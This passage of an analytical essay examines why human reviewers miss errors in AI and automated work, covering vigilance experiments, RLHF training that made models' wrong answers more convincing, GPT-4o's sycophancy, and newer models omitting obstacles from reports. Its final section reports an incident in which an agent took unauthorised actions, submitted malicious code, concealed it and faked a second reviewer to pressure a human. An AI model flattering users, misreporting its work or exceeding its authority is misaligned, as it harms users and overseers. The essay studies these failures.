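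In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off without repairing the meters it had been monitoring. The constant group improved but never caught up with the others, so the obvious breakdown restored only some of their attention.

In the 1993 experiments, participants detected malfunctions very efficiently when watching for them was their only task, and it no longer mattered whether the system's reliability varied. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were approving commands while trying to get something else done, and every earlier prompt had been routine. A company might catch more dangerous commands by giving the approvals to someone with no code to finish. But that person might not stay alert for long, because a full-time reviewer of a good system sees very few faults.

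Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

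A more reliable AI can let fewer errors through overall, even if the reviewer misses a much larger share of them, because there are far fewer to catch. At Wolfe's rates, 1,000 images with 500 targets would produce 35 misses, and 1,000 images with 10 targets would produce 3. Rarity is a serious problem where one missed error can do enormous damage, or where the company counts on the reviewer to catch nearly everything.

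The rare-target effect is also hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. They tried planting more targets instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and a T was present in 10 percent of ordinary trials. Half of the students also got 50 extra trials that always contained a T, followed by feedback, and they found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. The other half got the extra trials in a single batch, with a T in only half of them, and improved about as much. False alarms remained rare.

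Planted errors increase the scrutiny they are supposed to measure. This helps if the goal is to make reviewers more careful, but it distorts the measurement, because reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors during a test than in a normal week. Planting fewer errors reduces the distortion, but it then takes longer to get a reliable figure. Anthropic used only one command per person, which kept the distortion small but revealed almost nothing about any individual.

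The benefit was also narrow. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, the planted targets mainly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that students had learned which shapes to look for rather than inspecting more of the display. Reviewers who regularly see planted commands to delete a database might therefore get better at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Airport security faces the same problem when it adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

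The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. Yet people can improve at some kinds of checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of tasks in which participants found and fixed a silent defect rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second.

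### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

A reviewer may also reduce their effort deliberately. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which a worker can either follow the AI or make an effort and always get the answer right. Suppose the burden of that effort is a fifth as large as the worker's benefit from a right answer. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, following it carries a 25 percent risk of error, so the worker makes the effort and gets every answer right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the risk is only 15 percent, so the worker follows it. The better AI leaves the worker better off but the employer worse off, because the share of right answers falls from 100 percent to 85 percent.

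To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. He knew the right answers because the applications came from people who had taken an international skills test. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They knew how reliable their AI was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

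| AI assistance | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. But recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the stronger AI probably didn't make them less attentive. The weaker one seems to have made recruiters work harder than usual, perhaps because they knew it was wrong a quarter of the time. They opened about as many sections of each application as the other recruiters did, so they didn't spend the extra time gathering more information.

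The effect on results is less certain. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which also counted their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. The stronger one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did.

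Collins also makes a more basic objection. The stronger AI was right 85 percent of the time by itself, but only 74 percent of decisions were right once recruiters could overrule it, so on this task they would have done better to pay less attention. Recruiters whose AI was always right, and who had read that it was right in more than 99 percent of cases, still got 15 percent of their decisions wrong by overruling it. More scrutiny helps only if the reviewer has knowledge the system lacks, and recruiters judging mathematical ability from a short CV mostly had none.

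The same objection applies to any company that rewards reviewers for catching planted errors but ignores the sound work they reject, though not to Anthropic's test, where the danger was plain from the command itself.

### Harsh and lenient marks from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that teachers missed an AI's errors selectively, depending on whether the mark it proposed was too harsh or too lenient. Simply paying less attention to the AI's work should have led them to miss both kinds. The study gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had proposed it and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. The rest saw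 one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient.

Teachers were less inclined to correct a harsh mark when it came from the AI. Their final marks were an average of 1.59 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.39 when the harsh mark came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the colleague group's average distance from the fair mark. For the lenient mark, the stated source made no significant difference.

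These results count against a general tendency to accept whatever an AI produces. They also can't be due to habituation, steady reliability or a long run without faults, because each teacher saw only one proposed mark. The fair mark was easy to work out from the list, so most of the teachers probably noticed the error. They seem to have been more willing to let a harsh mark stand if a machine had given it. The direction may depend on the profession, since the Maryland judges in the study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues showed the opposite tendency.

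Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

The label also mattered less than the proposed mark. The proposed mark was off by 3 points, and teachers in every group ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average. They had little reason to try hard, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But teachers corrected only about half of an obvious error when they thought a colleague had made it, so their review of colleagues' marks is a poor standard for judging oversight of AI.

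### The missing second party

These experiments remove nearly everything that could lead to a truce, which isolates what reviewers attend to, what they expect and, in the teachers' case, whose errors they are willing to correct. Testers could reject a command without delaying anyone's release. No senior colleague had recommended the heart-sound AI to the physicians, and the people in the flight simulator dealt only with instruments. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did have an employer whose interest in their effort differed from their own, but it paid them for accuracy and had no objection to their disagreeing with the AI. The Greek teachers' colleague was fictitious, so no real colleague would learn that they had changed the mark.

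Low catch rates can therefore arise without a truce. If a company plants errors and its reviewers catch one in seven, it knows that scrutiny is low, but it can't tell from that rate whether the cause is fear of objecting, boredom, or good experience with the tool.

A high catch rate would not rule out a truce either, because a reviewer may flag a fault when a researcher is asking and approve the same fault when a teammate is waiting to release. Comparing the two situations would be more informative than either result alone. If reviewers flag a planted error in a confidential test but approve an equally obvious one when the rejection would carry their name, they have kept quiet about a fault they saw, rather than missed it through inattention. A truce is only one possible reason for their silence.

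## How AI systems come to fit what people approve

Developers often use people's approval to train the next version of an AI system, so the faults in its work can change with people's responses, unlike the faults that experimenters plant. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that careless approval could shape a system in this way, though they had not observed it. An episode at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and an academic experiment provide evidence that approval changes the system, which is half of that loop.

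### How approval becomes a training signal

A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first rate a sample of a model's answers. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model then writes many answers and the reward model scores them. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

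Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it gets in training. Only the score changes the model. If raters overlook a fault, it doesn't lower the score, so training does nothing to remove it.

Suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, 30 percent are obviously wrong and 10 percent are wrong in a way that raters miss. The raters therefore approve 70 percent of the answers. If the next version produces only answers like those, about 86 percent of its answers will be correct and 14 percent will be subtly wrong. The model has improved, which is a good reason to train it this way. But the raters used to catch 30 of every 40 wrong answers and now catch none, although they are as careful as before. A company might wrongly blame the raters for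 this drop.

Training makes the model worse if raters prefer wrong answers, perhaps because those answers sound more confident. Suppose raters approve 90 percent of subtly wrong answers and 80 percent of correct ones. Each round of training on approved answers then raises the ratio of wrong answers to correct ones by an eighth. If the ratio starts at one to six, wrong answers outnumber correct ones after 16 rounds. Real training is less mechanical and uses other signals too, but a fault that raters reward is more dangerous than one they fail to notice.

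None of this requires the model to have a plan or to know anything about its raters. The people who rate answers for training are often not the people who later review the system's work, so the system will fit its reviewers only to the extent that they overlook the same things the raters did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The way OpenAI combined its reward signals may be enough to explain the behaviour, without the motive that this wording suggests.

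OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

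Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If one change makes user ratings 20 percent of the total score, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change adds another 20 percentage points, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Either change alone would have left the candid reply ahead.

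Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process had no test for it.

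OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the signals from users were positive, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied in part on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on ratings of the same kind. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its replies are better. The testers could not quantify their findings, but their check was more independent because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written standards, which discourage sycophancy.

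OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made it clear that the model was flattering users excessively. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The problem was found quickly because many people can recognise such flattery. If the model had instead become better at presenting wrong figures convincingly, the same users might have kept pressing the thumbs-up button.

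In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with faults they never discover.

It is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings.

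### Whether the testers had entered a truce

OpenAI's decision to set aside the testers' unease fits the four marks of a truce poorly. The testers and the people who decided on the release may have had different interests, but OpenAI describes only a disagreement about which evidence to trust. It gives no sign that the testers had toned down their reports because earlier ones had changed nothing. The disagreement was not unspoken, since some testers objected and the company overruled them. OpenAI also mentions no penalty for objecting. But because OpenAI wrote the account, it could have left out pressures that the testers would have described.

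A decision like this one could still lead to a tacit truce. Testers who learn that concerns they can't quantify never stop a release may stop raising them, and managers may then take their silence for approval. OpenAI's promise to block releases over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good, should work against that. The promise would be more convincing if OpenAI could point to a release it had since blocked over testers' concerns.

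### Wrong answers that became harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can hide faults from people who are looking for them. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge work the models produced before and after the training. The reviewers did not know which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers.

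In the second task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of the tests supplied with each problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. It matched the reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the reviewers matched one another (0.63).

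| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the model's work after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, reviewers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

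The reviewers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests. On the question task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. Time spent is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, but these figures show no sign that the reviewers had become lazier.

Instead, training had changed the kinds of faults the model produced. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and its faulty programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, its arguments were more consistent and sometimes included invented evidence that looked authoritative. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the reviewers thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the earlier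 model's passed 58.3 percent, but reviewers found the fault in the earlier program more easily.

In a further comparison, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the gap between what the reward measured and what the researchers wanted, not RLHF itself.

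These results suggest another explanation for the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub. The reviewers may have been trying as hard as ever while the faults became harder to see.

The set-up probably explains much of the effect's size. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. Reviewers had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument, and they were wrong more than 40 percent of the time even before the training. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers rewarded programs for passing simple tests and the reviewers then checked them with simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is more persuasive on this point, since the reward came from ordinary users' preferences.

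The models were also very small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies now combine many reward signals, and automatic checks of correctness, where they exist, should counteract the effect. Wen and colleagues showed that training for approval alone can push a model towards convincing errors, but their figures can't be used to estimate how often current systems make them.

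Newer models may have a similar problem. *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (AI Frontier, January 2026), a newsletter article, summarises a test published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs gave nine models a program that referred to a column missing from its data. GPT-4 handled the problem well in all ten trials, while GPT-5 gave plausible but wrong solutions every time. The article suggests that developers had trained newer models on whether users accepted their code. That is a guess based on one task, and the test did not examine how the models were trained.

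### Obstacles that go unreported

A reviewer can also miss a problem because the system's report leaves it out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The company's safety report, quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

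A report largely determines what its reader will ask about, so an unreported obstacle draws no questions. Suppose an agent has to update a sales forecast from three regional files and one is missing. If it reports that it used last year's figures for that region, the manager may ask why, look for the file or send the work back. If it reports only that the forecast is ready, the manager sees an ordinary completed task. To ask about the missing file, the manager would have to suspect that something was missing and check the work against its sources.

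Training on approval could encourage AI systems to leave obstacles out of their reports. Suppose reviewers approve 95 percent of reports that mention no obstacle and 70 percent of reports that mention one, but reject any report in which they discover an omission. Leaving the obstacle out then earns more approvals unless reviewers discover at least about 26 percent of omissions. If they approved 90 percent of the reports that mentioned an obstacle, discovering 6 percent of omissions would be enough to make mentioning it earn more approvals. Reviewers who treat a frank report as a failure therefore reward omissions, even if they would be angry to learn of one.

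Approval may not have caused the omissions in GPT-6.2. OpenAI says the new models do demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so training for brevity might have removed useful warnings along with the padding. The approval may not have come from people, either. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If this one commentator's impression is right, people are using a model that has adapted to an automated judge.

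OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models could evidently notice and report many of the obstacles when told to. But OpenAI knew to add the instructions because its tests had revealed the problem. A company that relied on user complaints might have waited much longer, since most users would not have known what was missing.

### A study of both sides

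Wen and colleagues changed the system and found that reviewers caught fewer faults even though they tried equally hard. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers over time but could not tell how the code's faults had changed. Evidence of mutual adjustment would have to show the system and its reviewers changing in response to each other.

To observe both, researchers could follow a group of reviewers for a year and keep a copy of the system from the start. At the end, the reviewers and a group of newcomers would each judge two sets of work with known faults, one from the old copy and one from the current version. If the original reviewers caught fewer faults in the old copy's work than they had a year earlier, their checking would have declined. If the newcomers caught fewer faults in the current version's work than in the old copy's, the faults would have become harder to find.

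The two changes could still have separate causes. Researchers could test whether lax approval produces faults that are harder to see. They could train one copy of a model on verdicts from rested reviewers and another on verdicts from tired ones, then have fresh reviewers judge both without knowing which was which.

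## Interviews, investigations and accident reports

Experiments can show that reviewers miss faults, but they rarely reveal what a reviewer would have lost by speaking up at work. Interviewers can ask about that directly, and accident investigators can obtain video, phone records and company memos written only for insiders. If a truce was in force, such evidence should show who had reason to object, what they stood to lose by objecting and who gained from their silence. This kind of evidence is scarce, and Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

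### How AI users describe their own checking

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. They asked them to recall times when they had accepted an AI's output without evaluating it carefully. Some interviewees checked less on purpose when they were rushed or little was at stake, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had checked less.

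The participants were mostly weighing their own time. The clearest outside pressure they described was competition. One expected people who avoid AI tools to fall behind those who use them. None described being afraid to upset a manager or colleague, but the interviewers asked mainly about attention and awareness, so a truce at work could easily have gone unmentioned.

A visible failure could bring scrutiny back. One participant said that discovering an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". To see how long the renewed scrutiny lasts, the researchers had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in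 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The second figure comes from only six people. It is also lower than the 39 percent of hidden defects that participants fixed before a visible failure, so a return to their earlier level of scrutiny would not fully explain it. The six may have decided after one uneventful task that the trouble was over, or they may have happened to draw harder tasks, since difficulty varied a lot.

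People who missed a hidden defect were usually confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. They were better at judging changes in their own effort. When they thought they had checked more thoroughly than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have caught the defect. So an interview is fairly good evidence that someone has relaxed, but it can't reliably show that they checked well enough.

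Hearing about other people's failures can also make a reviewer more careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A quarter of the survey respondents said their attention was limited or had declined. Knowing about failures doesn't always make people more careful, though. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

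### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

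The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined a collision was imminent, it could no longer prevent one within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the operator. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show the whole time, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

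The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and the streaming records contradicted her about the phone. If the investigators had relied on her word, they might have blamed the tablet's design. People may be the only source on why they kept quiet about something, but investigators need to check what people say they did against records.

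Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the notes simpler and having one operator per car let the company put more cars on the road. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a partner who, as the NTSB notes, could have spotted hazards and served as a reminder of her duties.

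Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the video. Uber said managers did random spot-checks, but it could not document how often, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. It conceded that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever watched a recording of the operator involved in the Tempe crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

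Several people therefore had a reason to object. Operators could have complained about watching alone or reported colleagues who used phones, but a colleague reported for phone use could have been dismissed. A supervisor who looked for violations would have made more work for themselves and perhaps lost staff. Silence made the operators' work less tedious and let Uber run more cars. These incentives would support a truce, but they don't prove that one existed. The NTSB attributed the failure to an inadequate safety culture, which could equally mean that supervisors never thought about the recordings.

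The dismissals weaken the truce explanation, because they show that Uber enforced the rule when it learned of a violation. They fit the inspection game better, since Uber combined a severe penalty with rare checks, and in that game a heavier penalty reduces checking but not violations.

The NTSB emphasised automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and complacency may explain why watching a show came to seem safe. It fits less well with starting the show before the trip and leaving it on throughout, which looks like a decision by someone who did not expect anyone to check.

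In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for recognising that this loss of vigilance was inevitable but still naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The criticism is reasonable, since the NTSB's own evidence is that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. But the operator chose to use her phone, and she could have left it in her purse. The argument matters most for what happens next, because a company that blames the operator will replace her and leave the next one alone with the same camera that nobody checks.

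Earlier warnings had not changed the arrangement either. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Most were minor rear-end collisions, so each could be taken for an ordinary traffic accident. Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

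An Arizona order issued less than three weeks before the crash required companies to file a written safety statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in each car, so it did not have to file one. The operator's presence in the car that crashed counted as a safeguard, but neither Uber nor the state was checking whether she watched the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video and no longer had the option of not looking. Uber also retrained its operators, shortened their shifts, improved the software and limited testing to a one-mile loop at 25 miles per hour, so it's unclear from later results how much the closer supervision helped.

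### Doctors and case managers at health insurers

Uber's supervisors left operators largely alone, but reporting on two American health insurers describes employers who set the pace of review or the conclusion reviewers should reach. The ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Where the two did not match, company doctors signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

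Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said nobody was refused care, because the review happened after treatment. That answers the charge that patients went untreated, but a patient whose claim is denied can still be left with the bill.

The doctors had a reason to object, because their signatures implied a medical judgement. Cigna saved money on claims and the doctors saved effort. Opening the files would have taken a doctor time, but it is unclear what else the doctor would have lost. The arrangement may have had more in common with the no-smoking rule at Gouldner's gypsum plant, which nobody inside wanted to enforce. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and a signature can satisfy an outsider who never asks how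 long the review took.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth openly pressured staff to follow an algorithm's predictions. The company manages the care of older patients in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres after they leave hospital, and the algorithm predicted how long each patient would need to stay. In their series *Denied by AI* (2023), Ross and Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the prediction, and later within 1 percent. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the algorithm predicted a total of 1,000 days for a case manager's patients, a 1 percent target would mean the actual total could differ by at most 10 days.

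UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was only a guide for planning care and that its medical directors decided coverage under Medicare's rules. Even if that is true, the staff who knew the patients best had a strong reason not to argue for a longer stay.

A target like this is an order rather than a truce, because management stated both the terms and the penalty. It also makes the algorithm's accuracy hard to judge. If staff must make stays match the predictions, even poor predictions will look accurate, and a manager who later compares the two will find little reason for more scrutiny.

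Patients sued both companies. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let claims for breach of contract proceed. The following month, a federal judge in California let part of a case against Cigna proceed. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. Sworn testimony from employees could reveal more than the leaked records do, particularly about what happened to anyone who disagreed.

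### Bank examiners who feared to disagree

The best direct evidence that reviewers held back for fear of the consequences comes from a regulator. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed to prevent the crisis. Beim had access to the bank's staff and wrote his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) for the bank's president. It became public only when a federal inquiry into the crisis released it.

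Staff told Beim they were afraid to contradict their superiors. Many people had to agree on findings, which tended to water them down. Some also thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks and so pressed problems less forcefully. One said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Two different settlements seem to be mixed together here. The one inside the New York Fed looks like a truce, since junior staff expected to suffer for raising their concerns and managers were spared arguments. The one between examiners and banks was closer to capture if the examiners had come to see things as the banks did. But examiners also depended on the banks for information, and some believed they would get more of it by being friendly. An examiner who keeps quiet to protect a source still wants to find faults. Resident inspectors in AI companies could face the same difficulty.

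One weakness of Beim's interviews is that by 2009 everyone knew the banks had been in trouble, and an examiner who had missed the problems would have found it comforting to remember being silenced. The answers are still useful evidence because staff were criticising their own employer in a document written for its president.

A later dispute offers limited evidence that the fear could be realistic. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, said she was fired for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial. Colleagues who watched the case might reasonably have concluded that objecting was risky, whichever side was right.

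### The seals on the space shuttle Challenger

Reviewers can also stop objecting because they have been persuaded. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these rings since the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

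The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this fault became acceptable in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design allowed for no damage to the seals. When damage appeared, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next damaged seal was within their experience. When the damage was worse, they repeated the analysis and widened the limit. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

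Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had discussed the seals repeatedly in formal reviews, which counts against the simpler explanation that they knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. Before the eve of the launch, this was hardly a truce, because the engineers kept examining the seals and wrote down their reasons. Their standard moved, but each step looked small to the people taking it. An AI team could drift in the same way if it kept approving a recurring fault because its last few occurrences had done no damage, and its records would still be full of careful reasoning.

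On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One told a colleague to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they reversed the recommendation. Maintaining the objection would have risked displeasing NASA, Thiokol's most important customer, which stood to lose a launch date.

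In Vaughan's view, people followed their usual rules even in this meeting, because NASA had always demanded firm data and the engineers had limited data on cold weather. But the contractor had previously needed to show that it was safe to fly, and that night its engineers felt they had to prove that it was unsafe. Reviewers of AI work face a similar reversal if they must demonstrate harm before they can withhold approval.

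### A malicious change that a person refused

In July 2026, a person did refuse an AI agent's work, under pressure that the agent had created. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

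In the most serious case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project, myNetwork, because it had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would help it complete its task. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts an interview with Sinan Can Demir, the student in Texas who noticed the code and warned the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

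The agent altered the code to hide what it had done and insisted that the maintainer accept the code. It then used a second fake account to say that another user had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

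Demir had less to lose by objecting than most of the reviewers in this section. He had no manager waiting for a release and no working relationship with the person he accused. The worst likely outcome was public embarrassment for wrongly accusing a volunteer. The agent used a fake reviewer to try to make objecting harder, by making him look like the only person who saw a problem. In a company, a colleague's honest but careless approval could put the same pressure on a reviewer. Instead of continuing to argue, Demir ran a test whose result did not depend on anyone's opinion.

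Unlike the doctors who signed Cigna's denials, the maintainer stood to lose from a bad approval and so had a clearer interest in refusing. The project was the maintainer's own, and its users would have suffered.

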